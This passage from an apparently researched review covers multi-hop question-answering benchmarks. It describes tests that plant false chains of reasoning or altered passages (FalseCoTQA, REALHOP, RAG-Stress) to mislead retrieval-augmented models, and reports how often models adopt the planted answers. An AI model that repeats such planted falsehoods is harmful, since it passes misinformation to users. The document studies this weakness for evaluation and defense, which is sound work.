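A false bridge can be harder to detect than a false answer because the next search returns accurate passages about the wrong thing, as in the question about the Korean queen. A false chain has the same effect without another search because both links are already in the prompt.

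A gap in the evidence is easy to overlook when the remaining text allows a good guess. Yun and colleagues show a model that received a passage about Greenfield and correctly answered "Hancock County", but replied that the question was unanswerable when asked where Dismore was born. It had apparently picked the county in the passage, and exact match gives full credit for such a guess.

### False chains and near misses

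FalseCoTQA (2025) adds false chains of thought to the evidence for multi-hop questions. The chains are grounded in knowledge about the topic, which makes them plausible. Tao and colleagues gave 300 of its questions, based on MuSiQue, to the three 2026 models they had tested on HotpotQA. They also tried 300 HotpotQA questions with two added paragraphs that form a false chain. The models' average accuracy was:

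| Questions | All evidence | One piece of gold evidence removed | Other text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 36.3% | 59.9% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 87.8% | 44.8% | 86.4% |

The models scored about 24 points lower on FalseCoTQA than on ordinary MuSiQue questions. The two samples contain different questions, so the false chains may not account for the whole difference. On HotpotQA, the false chains did not visibly reduce accuracy when all the evidence was present. When a gold passage was missing, however, accuracy was 25 points lower with false chains than on the ordinary questions, so a false chain may be most harmful when it fills a gap in the true one.

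These scores don't show how the models failed. If a necessary passage is missing, abstaining is a good response, but it counts as a failure here, just as giving the planted wrong answer does.

Tao and colleagues' own benchmark, REALHOP, allows a cleaner comparison because it rewrites existing questions. Its competing chains are complete and true, but one relation in each doesn't fit the question. One question is about a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. The son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, while Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A model that overlooks the difference between a son and a nephew gives the wrong museum.

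The three models answered 68.5% to 83.5% of 790 rewritten MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 86.1% to 88.7% of the originals. About two thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a planted chain, so most errors came from following one of these chains.

Six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did much worse. On a smaller set of 73 questions, Tao and colleagues added the changes separately:

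| Version of the questions | Six earlier models | Three 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 94.9% |
| Invented names, some facts split over several sentences | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| The same, with loosely built competing chains | 34.2% | 89.8% |
| The same, with strict competing chains | 25.3% | 87.9% |
| Both kinds of competing chain | 19.5% | 82.8% |

A strict chain differs from the question in only one relation. For example, it might involve someone who translated a manuscript instead of writing it. When both kinds of chain were present, the earlier models lost about 39 points and the newer ones lost about 10. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.9% to 37.0%, although it was already a reasoning model.

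The best models also do well when the chains are scattered through long documents. On 216 such questions, with prompts of up to 575,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%. Fourteen other models scored between 26% and 55%. Length and competing chains both make these questions harder, so the scores don't show how much each contributes.

### Replacing every fact in the chain

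*CRiT-QA* also starts from MuSiQue but makes the correct answer itself contrary to fact. Yun and colleagues used a language model to build it in four steps:

1. The model turns the gold passages for a question into a chain of subject, relation and object.
2. It keeps the question and its relations but replaces each intermediate answer and the final answer with an invented one. Dismore's birthplace would become a fictional town in a fictional county.
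3. It rewrites the gold passages to match, so that they agree with each other.
4. It writes distractor chains that leave the correct chain at different hops. A question with four hops gets four of them. Each wrong entity has the same type as the right one, so a reader can't find the answer just by looking for a county.

Yun and colleagues tested ten models and told them to answer only from the supplied text. The percentages in the paper imply a test set of about 2,400 questions. For two of the models, they also measured the effect of each change on exact match:

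| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The original gold passages | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| The rewritten passages | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| The rewritten passages and distractor chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| The question alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini's score with distractor chains is uncertain because the paper's main results list 44.3 for the same test. That figure agrees with the paper's results by number of hops, and would mean that the distractors lowered the score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1.

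Yun and colleagues attribute the drop between the first and second rows to the difficulty of overriding memorized facts. But memory can also help a model answer the original questions, and invented facts remove that help even if they cause no conflict. The rewriting may also have introduced errors. Counting how often a model gave the true answer instead of the invented one would help separate these causes.

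Questions with more hops were harder. GPT-4o scored 43.8 on two-hop questions and 31.9 on four-hop ones. Four-hop questions also come with more distractor chains, so the lower score may not be due to the extra hops alone.

### When following the passage is the mistake

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes one statement in a passage that supports the correct answer, so that the passage supports a wrong answer of the same type. In one example, the correct answer is *Tomb Raider* and the altered passage supports *Uncharted*. *RAG-Stress* counts a model as wrong if it follows the altered passage, whereas *CRiT-QA* would count it as right.

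Neither rule is right in general. Suppose the passage and the model's memory disagree, the passage comes from a source that is right with probability $r$, and the model's memory on such questions is right with probability $m$. If their errors are independent, following the passage is the better choice when

$$r(1-m) > m(1-r),$$

which simplifies to $r > m$. *CRiT-QA* treats the passages as always right, and *RAG-Stress* uses only cases where the altered passage is wrong and the model's memory is right. On the web, $r$ lies somewhere between, and it varies with the topic. A recent page about a basketball player's team should usually override an older memory, while an anonymous page that moves Greenfield to another county should not.

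To measure how often a false passage replaces a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues first ask each question without passages. They then calculate a misleading rate:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{planted answer given, correct answer not given}}{\text{questions answered correctly without passages}}.$$

The measure doesn't count an answer as misled if it mentions both candidates, which allows a model to report a conflict. *CRiT-QA* uses exact match, which gives no credit for such an answer.

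Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems with two instructions. The strict one tells the model to trust the documents even if they seem mistaken. The soft one lets it rely on its own knowledge when the two conflict. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the misleading rates were as follows, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the passage:

| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
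|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Average of seven models used through an API, including these two | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four trained search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The soft column is the better measure of how readily a model accepts a false passage, because under the strict instruction a model that gives the false answer is following the instruction. The search agents, which include Search-R1, had the highest rates in both columns. Their training rewarded them for answering from retrieved text, which may have made them more likely to accept false passages. However, the agents differ from the other models in other ways too, and Zhou and colleagues turned off live search, so an agent couldn't look for a second source.

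Rates were higher on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, averaging 36.6% and 32.9% across all fifteen systems under the strict instruction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a false intermediate fact, or bridge, can support a coherent but wrong chain of reasoning. But they altered the statement containing the final answer, so their test doesn't show what a false bridge would do. They note that testing this would require matched edits to bridges and final answers.

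With unaltered passages from TriviaQA, accuracy under the soft and strict instructions differed by half a point or less on average in each group of systems. In a separate check on 500 questions, the strict instruction made two 8-billion-parameter models adopt the false answer more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points, and didn't clearly help them use a good passage to correct a mistake. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) also reports better HotpotQA scores with a soft instruction than with a strict one.

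Misleading passages can lower a model's accuracy even when the prompt tells it to be skeptical. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), one model answered 92.8% of a set of factual questions correctly from memory but only 36.0% when given misleading passages, although the prompt told it to put the correct answer first and distrust the text where necessary.

### Missing evidence and the choice to abstain

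A system can respond to a missing fact by searching again, answering from memory or abstaining. If ExecutionRAG, the checklist agent that Wei and colleagues built, runs out of search budget while a sub-question is still open, it returns a partial answer and lists what it couldn't support. For the Dismore question, it could report Greenfield and add that it found no county.

Most of the agent's failures weren't of this kind. With one retriever, it failed to answer 533 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions correctly. It abstained on about 69 of those, and on 234 it gave a wrong answer without ever retrieving a necessary passage.

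The scoring counted abstentions as errors too. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should abstain when it is less than 50% sure. Exact match has no such penalty, so even a wild guess can only help the score, and training on that score does not reward a model for abstaining.

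Telling a model to abstain works better when evidence is missing than when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) takes questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and presents each with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading evidence. It tests three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters under five abstention policies. Explicit instructions to abstain helped, but the models abstained far less often when the passages were misleading. A misleading passage contains an answer, so a model that checks only whether an answer is present will not detect the problem.

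Larger models also miss many conflicts. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), which tests how models follow instructions when retrieval is imperfect, the best models recognized 40% to 44% of conflicts. DeepSeek-R1 recognized 44.3%, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out long reasoning first, recognized 18.5%. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

### Does more reasoning repair a bad passage?

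Reasoning gives a model a chance to compare a passage with other evidence, but also more room to build on a false premise. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on 2,766 examples from eleven datasets, including MuSiQue. They added either an unrelated document or a "hard negative", a text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Scores on MuSiQue were:

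| Model | No added text | Unrelated document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

Gemini had the highest score without added text, but its score fell 50 points when hard negatives were added, while DeepSeek-R1's fell 13. A high score on clean passages therefore didn't predict how well a model would handle misleading ones.

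Across the benchmarks, the models wrote more reasoning as the added text became more similar to the question, and their accuracy fell. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models treated similar text as useful information and devoted reasoning to it. However, similar text may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Testing whether length itself lowers accuracy would require holding the passage fixed and varying how long the model reasons.

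Added text doesn't always lengthen reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a long input to math problems cut the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 53%, from about 8,000 tokens to 3,800. Text that resembles the question may lead a model to analyze it, while a long prompt in general may make the model stop sooner.

Other results favor reasoning. Reasoning models consistently beat standard ones in *EnterpriseRAG*, and in Cao and colleagues' earlier tests with ordinary search results, GPT and Qwen models became less robust with reasoning turned off. But in the abstention experiment, adding a chain of thought to small models changed little.

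These findings may fit together because reasoning helps when a model has something to check a passage against. In the example about Evan Hale's son and nephew, the text contains everything needed to reject the wrong chain, and the 2026 models usually did so. If the only passage about Dismore's birthplace is false and the model doesn't remember the truth, more reasoning can't reveal the error and could only lead the model to search again.

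Tool use doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues found that retrievers and calculators improved scores on clean prompts but lowered them when the prompt contained distracting text. The models tended to rely on what the tools returned, and early mistakes carried over into later steps.

### Implicit questions remain untested

None of these experiments compares explicit with implicit questions. The questions in MuSiQue and HotpotQA state their steps, and many in TriviaQA need only one step. It is therefore unclear whether false passages widen the gap between the two kinds of question. However, in cases where Llama 2 reached an answer, random passages disrupted it more on StrategyQA than on 2WikiMultihopQA.

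StrategyQA would also be a poor test of false facts unless researchers chose the edits carefully. If a passage shifted Aristotle's death by a hundred years, the model could use the wrong date and still correctly answer that he never used a laptop, whereas changing a date would usually change the answer to a short-answer question. A fair comparison would need false facts that reverse the yes-or-no answer, as well as false plans, such as an argument that a lifeboat must be able to dive to the bottom of the sea.

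### Defenses and their cost on good passages

A system can avoid all harm from bad passages by ignoring every passage, so a defense also has to preserve the benefit of good ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested having the model check passages for conflicts with its own knowledge. This caught more misleading passages but substantially lowered performance on questions that the passages could answer. A separate entailment model recovered some of that loss, but it failed when the language model had learned the same error that the passage contained, because there was then no conflict to detect.

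Training on distracting text has produced mixed results. Lee and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only the final answer, and the other also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt. The results on MuSiQue with hard negatives were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
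|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 8.1 | 46.5 |
| Prompting | 22.0 | 13.1 | 52.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.2 | 7.1 | 22.9 |
| Reward for the answer | 22.4 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the right source | 20.5 | 30.3 | 51.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered all three scores, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. Rewarding the right source gave the best average over the eleven datasets, but it beat the simpler reward on MuSiQue for only one of the three models. Even a simple prompt raised scores by about five points here. Lee and colleagues report that their method also improves performance on clean prompts.

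Kim and Park avoid training and edit the model directly. Their method, SCoNE, works as follows:

1. Llama-3-8B reads 100 HotpotQA questions, each with two gold passages and eight distractors.
2. For each neuron, a small unit inside the network, a program estimates how much its response to the passages raises the probability of the correct answer.
3. The program looks for neurons whose contribution is large and also varies from question to question. A neuron that reacts equally to any text can't help the model tell useful passages from useless ones.
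4. It takes the five neurons that meet both conditions most often, out of 458,752, and multiplies their weights by seven.

Kim and Park then split the HotpotQA test questions by whether any retrieved passage contained the correct answer. They compared SCoNE with the unedited model and with PA-RAG, a fine-tuning method:

| Method | Answer in the passages | Answer not in the passages |
|---|---|---|
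| Unedited Llama-3-8B | 72.8% | 15.2% |
| PA-RAG | 81.3% | 13.4% |
| SCoNE | 79.5% | 19.6% |

PA-RAG made the model better at using good passages but slightly worse without them. SCoNE improved scores in both cases without slowing the model's answers. The benefit was smaller for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose overall HotpotQA score rose by only 1.5 points.

This comparison covers only passages that lack the answer, not passages that state a false one. SCoNE strengthens the neurons through which retrieved text influences the answer, so it might also make a model more likely to repeat a well-written falsehood. Testing SCoNE on altered passages like those in *RAG-Stress* would show whether this happens.

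## Tests that remove the route from the question

Most questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue name the steps that lead to their answers. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, argue that such questions test whether a model can carry out a plan, but not whether it can find one. Their benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that don't describe the route to the answer.

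### Path hints and attribute hints

Song and colleagues' main example is a question about Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer: "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" An agent can take each search step from the wording, looking up the brother (Chad Cornes), then Chad's stepmother (Nicole Cornes), then her husband (Graham Cornes). Song and colleagues call this a path hint.

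A question can also describe its answer by distinctive attributes. One version describes a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. The question gives no order of steps, but only Graham Cornes fits the whole description, so an agent can collect candidates and rule them out one by one. Song and colleagues put BrowseComp in this class. OpenAI released it in 2025 to test agents on facts that are hard to find on the open web.

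Attribute questions still leave some planning to the agent, which has to choose where to start. For example, a list of Labor candidates in 2007 is much shorter to search than a list of former footballers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) criticizes BrowseComp for a different reason, its reliance on black-box web search services, which make it hard to tell whether the agent or the search service caused a failure.

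### How WebDetective blocks the direct route

WebDetective's own version of the question is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" On the real Wikipedia, this takes one lookup. The number of hops depends on the available text, and Song and colleagues create the extra hops by changing the text:

1. They start from a question that one Wikipedia page answers by naming another page's subject, such as Graham Cornes.
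2. They remove the direct link between the two pages, and a program finds the shortest remaining chain of links. Here it runs from Kane to Chad to Nicole to Graham.
3. They take the sentence containing each link as evidence.
4. Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, tries to answer the question. They keep it only if the model fails from memory, succeeds with all the sentences, and fails whenever any one of them is missing.
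5. Two researchers check the remaining questions by hand. Of about 450, they kept 200 and rejected those whose wording gave away a step or whose evidence had a gap.

Agents then search a copy of Wikipedia that masks each name in the chain everywhere except on the page one hop earlier. Chad's name appears only on Kane's page, Nicole's only on Chad's, and Graham's only on Nicole's. An agent therefore can't skip ahead by searching for "Cornes" and "father". Just over half of the questions need two hops, 31% need three, and the rest need four to six.

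The evidence in the example makes the answer likely but not certain. A stepmother is a father's wife, but Nicole could have remarried, and Chad could be Kane's half-brother through their mother.

### A missing link and a missing strategy

StrategyQA's questions also don't state the steps needed to answer them. The question about Kane's father is implicit in this sandbox by Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb, because breaking it into steps requires the words "brother", "stepmother" and "husband", which it doesn't contain.

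A person can plan how to answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" before searching, just by realizing that the dates matter. But common sense isn't enough to predict that finding Kane's father requires going through Chad's stepmother. An agent has to open Kane's page, notice several possible leads and try them.

In WebDetective, each correct page supplies a fact and shows where to go next, so search can make up for the missing plan, which it rarely can in StrategyQA.

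### Separate scores for searching, answering and refusing

An agent can fail because it never found the evidence or because it misused the evidence it had. To separate these failures, Song and colleagues record which pages an agent visits. For each fact missing from those pages, they ask the underlying model to fill in a blank, such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". The agent has sufficient evidence if every fact in the chain was either on a page it visited or in its model's memory.

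The knowledge score is the share of questions with sufficient evidence. The search score also includes questions that the agent answered correctly without covering the chain, if it searched and used no more hops than the chain has.

Let $S$ be the questions with sufficient evidence and $I$ the others. Let $A$ be the questions the agent tried to answer, $A_c$ those it answered correctly, and $N$ those it refused. The scores for using evidence and for refusing are F1 scores, which simplify to

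$$F_{\text{use}} = \frac{2\,|A_c \cap S|}{|S| + |A|}, \qquad F_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{2\,|N \cap I|}{|I| + |N|}.$$

A combined generation score averages the two and multiplies the result by the knowledge score. Without the multiplication, an agent could score well by hardly searching and refusing nearly every question.

In the conference version of *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also accept routes other than the reference chain, counting the evidence as sufficient if a judge model can answer the question from the pages an agent visited. For example, one question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The reference chain goes through a single with the song as its B-side, but an agent could also find the album in the discography of the band, Belle and Sebastian.

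This example suggests that the masking has gaps, because the original rule should have hidden the album's title in the discography. The scores for GPT-5, o3-Pro and Grok-4 are the same in both versions of the paper, so it is unclear whether the extra rule affected them.

### Results by model

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question. Six of them show the range (all figures are percentages):

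| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge score | Search score | Use of evidence | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-4 | 50.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 56.2 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 48.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.5 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 24.2 | 6.6 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 |

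With 200 questions, the margin of error on accuracy is about 7 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since come out.

The F1 scores are hard to interpret on their own, but the underlying counts can be worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Right with sufficient evidence | Right without it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|---|
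| o3-Pro | 83 of 142 | 29 of 58 | 3 of 58 |
| GPT-5 | 88 of 158 | 13 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| Grok-4 | 84 of 148 | 17 of 52 | 19 of 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 of 148 | 14 of 52 | 13 of 52 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 41 of 145 | 2 of 55 | 2 of 55 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 18 of 109 | 9 of 91 | 58 of 91 |

Finding evidence wasn't the main difference between strong and weak models. Qwen3-235B had sufficient evidence about as often as Grok-4 but answered correctly half as often. Grok-4 made 19 justified refusals, but it also refused 30 questions for which it had sufficient evidence.

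Song and colleagues call o3-Pro and GPT-5 overconfident because the models rarely refuse to answer. The counts support this more for GPT-5 than for o3-Pro. When o3-Pro lacked evidence by this measure, it still answered half of the questions correctly, nearly as many as when it had the evidence. Of the 55 questions it attempted without the evidence, it got 29 right, just above the 50% threshold given earlier for a one-point penalty. GPT-5 got 13 of 40 right.

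Some of these correct answers may come from memory. The check in step 4 removed questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, but other models may have memorized answers to some of the remaining ones. The check also puts Qwen3-235B at a disadvantage, because every remaining question is one that a model of the same family and size failed to answer from memory.

To find out why models failed despite having sufficient evidence, Song and colleagues gave each model only the reference pages it had visited. If the model still failed, they called the failure forgetting. In these cases, the model could supply each missing fact when asked for it alone but couldn't combine it with the rest, much as in the compositionality gap. If the model succeeded, they concluded that clutter from its search had misled it.

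Averaged over all models, forgetting was more common than clutter by about 10 percentage points, but in the five most accurate models, clutter was at least as common. Among questions with sufficient evidence, GPT-5's rates were 17.7% for forgetting and 32.9% for clutter. The agents also sometimes gave up too early. One found Chad's name on Kane's page but declared the search hopeless without opening Chad's page.

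Song and colleagues built EvidenceLoop to address these failures. The system runs three agents in parallel for up to three rounds, stores what they find, and checks each claim against its source before accepting an answer. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 25.0%, or ten more correct answers. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts.

Song and colleagues conclude that current systems are good at following a given route but poor at discovering one. They show that the task is hard, but they report scores only for questions that don't state the route, so their results don't isolate the effect of leaving it out. Asking the same questions with the route stated, in the same masked Wikipedia, would measure that effect.

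### Do correct answers depend on every hop?

REALHOP takes a different approach, leaving the route in the question and testing whether models need it. Its deletion test, described earlier for HotpotQA, removes the evidence for one hop at a time after a model has answered correctly. Tao and colleagues call the result the behavioral necessity rate:

$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}^+|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih}).$$

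Here $\mathcal{I}^+$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly with all the evidence, and $H_i$ is the set of hops in question $i$. $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the answer is still correct when the evidence for hop $h$ is removed, and 0 otherwise. A four-hop question that the model still answers correctly after three of the four deletions contributes 0.25.

Tao and colleagues applied the test to three standard benchmarks and to FRAMES, a set of questions linked to Wikipedia articles. They also tested the rebuilt questions, which have invented names and competing chains. Single figures are averages over three 2026 models, and ranges run from the lowest model to the highest:

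| Questions | Correct with all evidence | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 27.4% |
| MuSiQue, rebuilt | 68.5–83.5% | 93.9–95.0% |
| FRAMES, 81 questions | 97.5–98.8% | 6.6–8.1% |
| FRAMES, rebuilt | 68.4–86.0% | 88.9–89.9% |

On the older benchmarks, a model can often answer without even following the steps given in the question, so Song and colleagues' criticism may be too mild in that respect.

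The figures for different benchmarks aren't fully comparable because the deletions differ in size. Deletions in MuSiQue remove a whole paragraph, while those in the original FRAMES questions remove mainly a quoted passage from an article of up to 24,000 characters, and the rest of the article may repeat the fact.

Tao and colleagues also split some facts in the rebuilt questions into two sentences. For example, one sentence might say that a manuscript is listed as entry E7 in a catalogue, and another that entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum.

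On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, about 90–93% of correct answers stayed correct when a similar amount of background text was deleted, so the missing evidence was the main cause of the failures. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions.

Such questions also separate models more clearly. The scores of 16 models spanned 13.9 points on multiple-choice questions from LongBench v2, a long-document benchmark, and 59.2 points on REALHOP's long-document questions in the same format. However, REALHOP's questions borrow only the style of LongBench v2's, so the wider range may partly reflect a different kind of task.

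### Sound steps that don't support the answer

A model can also have all the evidence and write only true steps, yet fail to answer the question. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2WikiMultihopQA that asks which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison, the director of *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, the director of *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first but answered *Please Give*.

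Chu and colleagues call a chain locally sound if the evidence or earlier steps support each step, and globally sufficient if the chain addresses the question asked and establishes the answer given. Screeners removed questions whose evidence didn't lead to a single correct answer, leaving 866 from 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question, and two people assessed each of the 2,598 responses.

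Of these, 79.3% were locally sound and 88.0% were globally sufficient, but only 73.7% were both. In 145 responses, every step was sound but the chain as a whole was not sufficient:

| What went wrong | Responses |
|---|---|
| The chain established the correct answer, but the model gave another | 69 |
| The chain pursued something the question didn't ask for | 51 |
| The chain stopped before establishing an answer | 25 |

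The second kind of error shows that a model can stray from the route even when the question states it. Unsupported steps were still more common, appearing in 539 responses. Chu and colleagues had turned off the Qwen models' thinking mode, so a model that reviews its work before answering may make fewer errors like the one about *Moonstruck*.

Checking each claim against the evidence catches few of these failures. Chu and colleagues tested three such checkers, each set to wrongly flag at most 5% of the reliable responses. The best caught 11.0% of the 145 cases. A judge that compared the chain with the question caught 66.7% of the chains that had the wrong target. Another judge, which compared the chain with the final answer, caught 56.5% of the cases where the model's final answer differed from the one it had established.

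Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples improved accuracy but made this problem worse. On average, the share of responses with sound steps but an insufficient chain rose from 5.4% to between 10.4% and 10.7%. Chu and colleagues' method, E-Closure, uses pairs of slightly different examples to train the model to change a step when the evidence it relies on changes, the chain when the question changes, and the answer when the chain changes.

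E-Closure had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, 92.8%. Its share was 6.2%, still slightly above that of the untrained models. GPT-5.6 Sol helped create the training data and graded the results, which may have favored methods trained on that data.

### Ambiguous and unnatural questions

Removing the route from a question could make it ambiguous or unlike anything people ask. Song and colleagues say they start from simple, unambiguous questions, each of which still has a single answer after the hints are removed. They also argue that real users rarely provide such hints. Their argument is convincing about the wording of questions, since people ask who someone's father is but hardly ever ask for the husband of the stepmother of his brother.

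The masked Wikipedia is less natural, since a real page about a well-known footballer may name his father. Song and colleagues found that agents couldn't tell a masked fact from one they hadn't searched for yet, so some failures may reflect the odd environment.

*LakeQA* hides the route without masking any text, for example by describing violent incidents in New York City public schools instead of naming the file "vadir-incidents". Its reviewers checked that each question sounded like one an expert would ask and had only one answer.

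A question that states its route can still be ambiguous. Chu and colleagues excluded 155 of the 1,300 questions they first sampled from the three standard benchmarks, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or badly formed. Tao and colleagues found similar faults in MuSiQue. One question asks which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. They judged that a four-hop question beginning "How were people from whom new coins were a proclamation of independence" couldn't be read as a single question.
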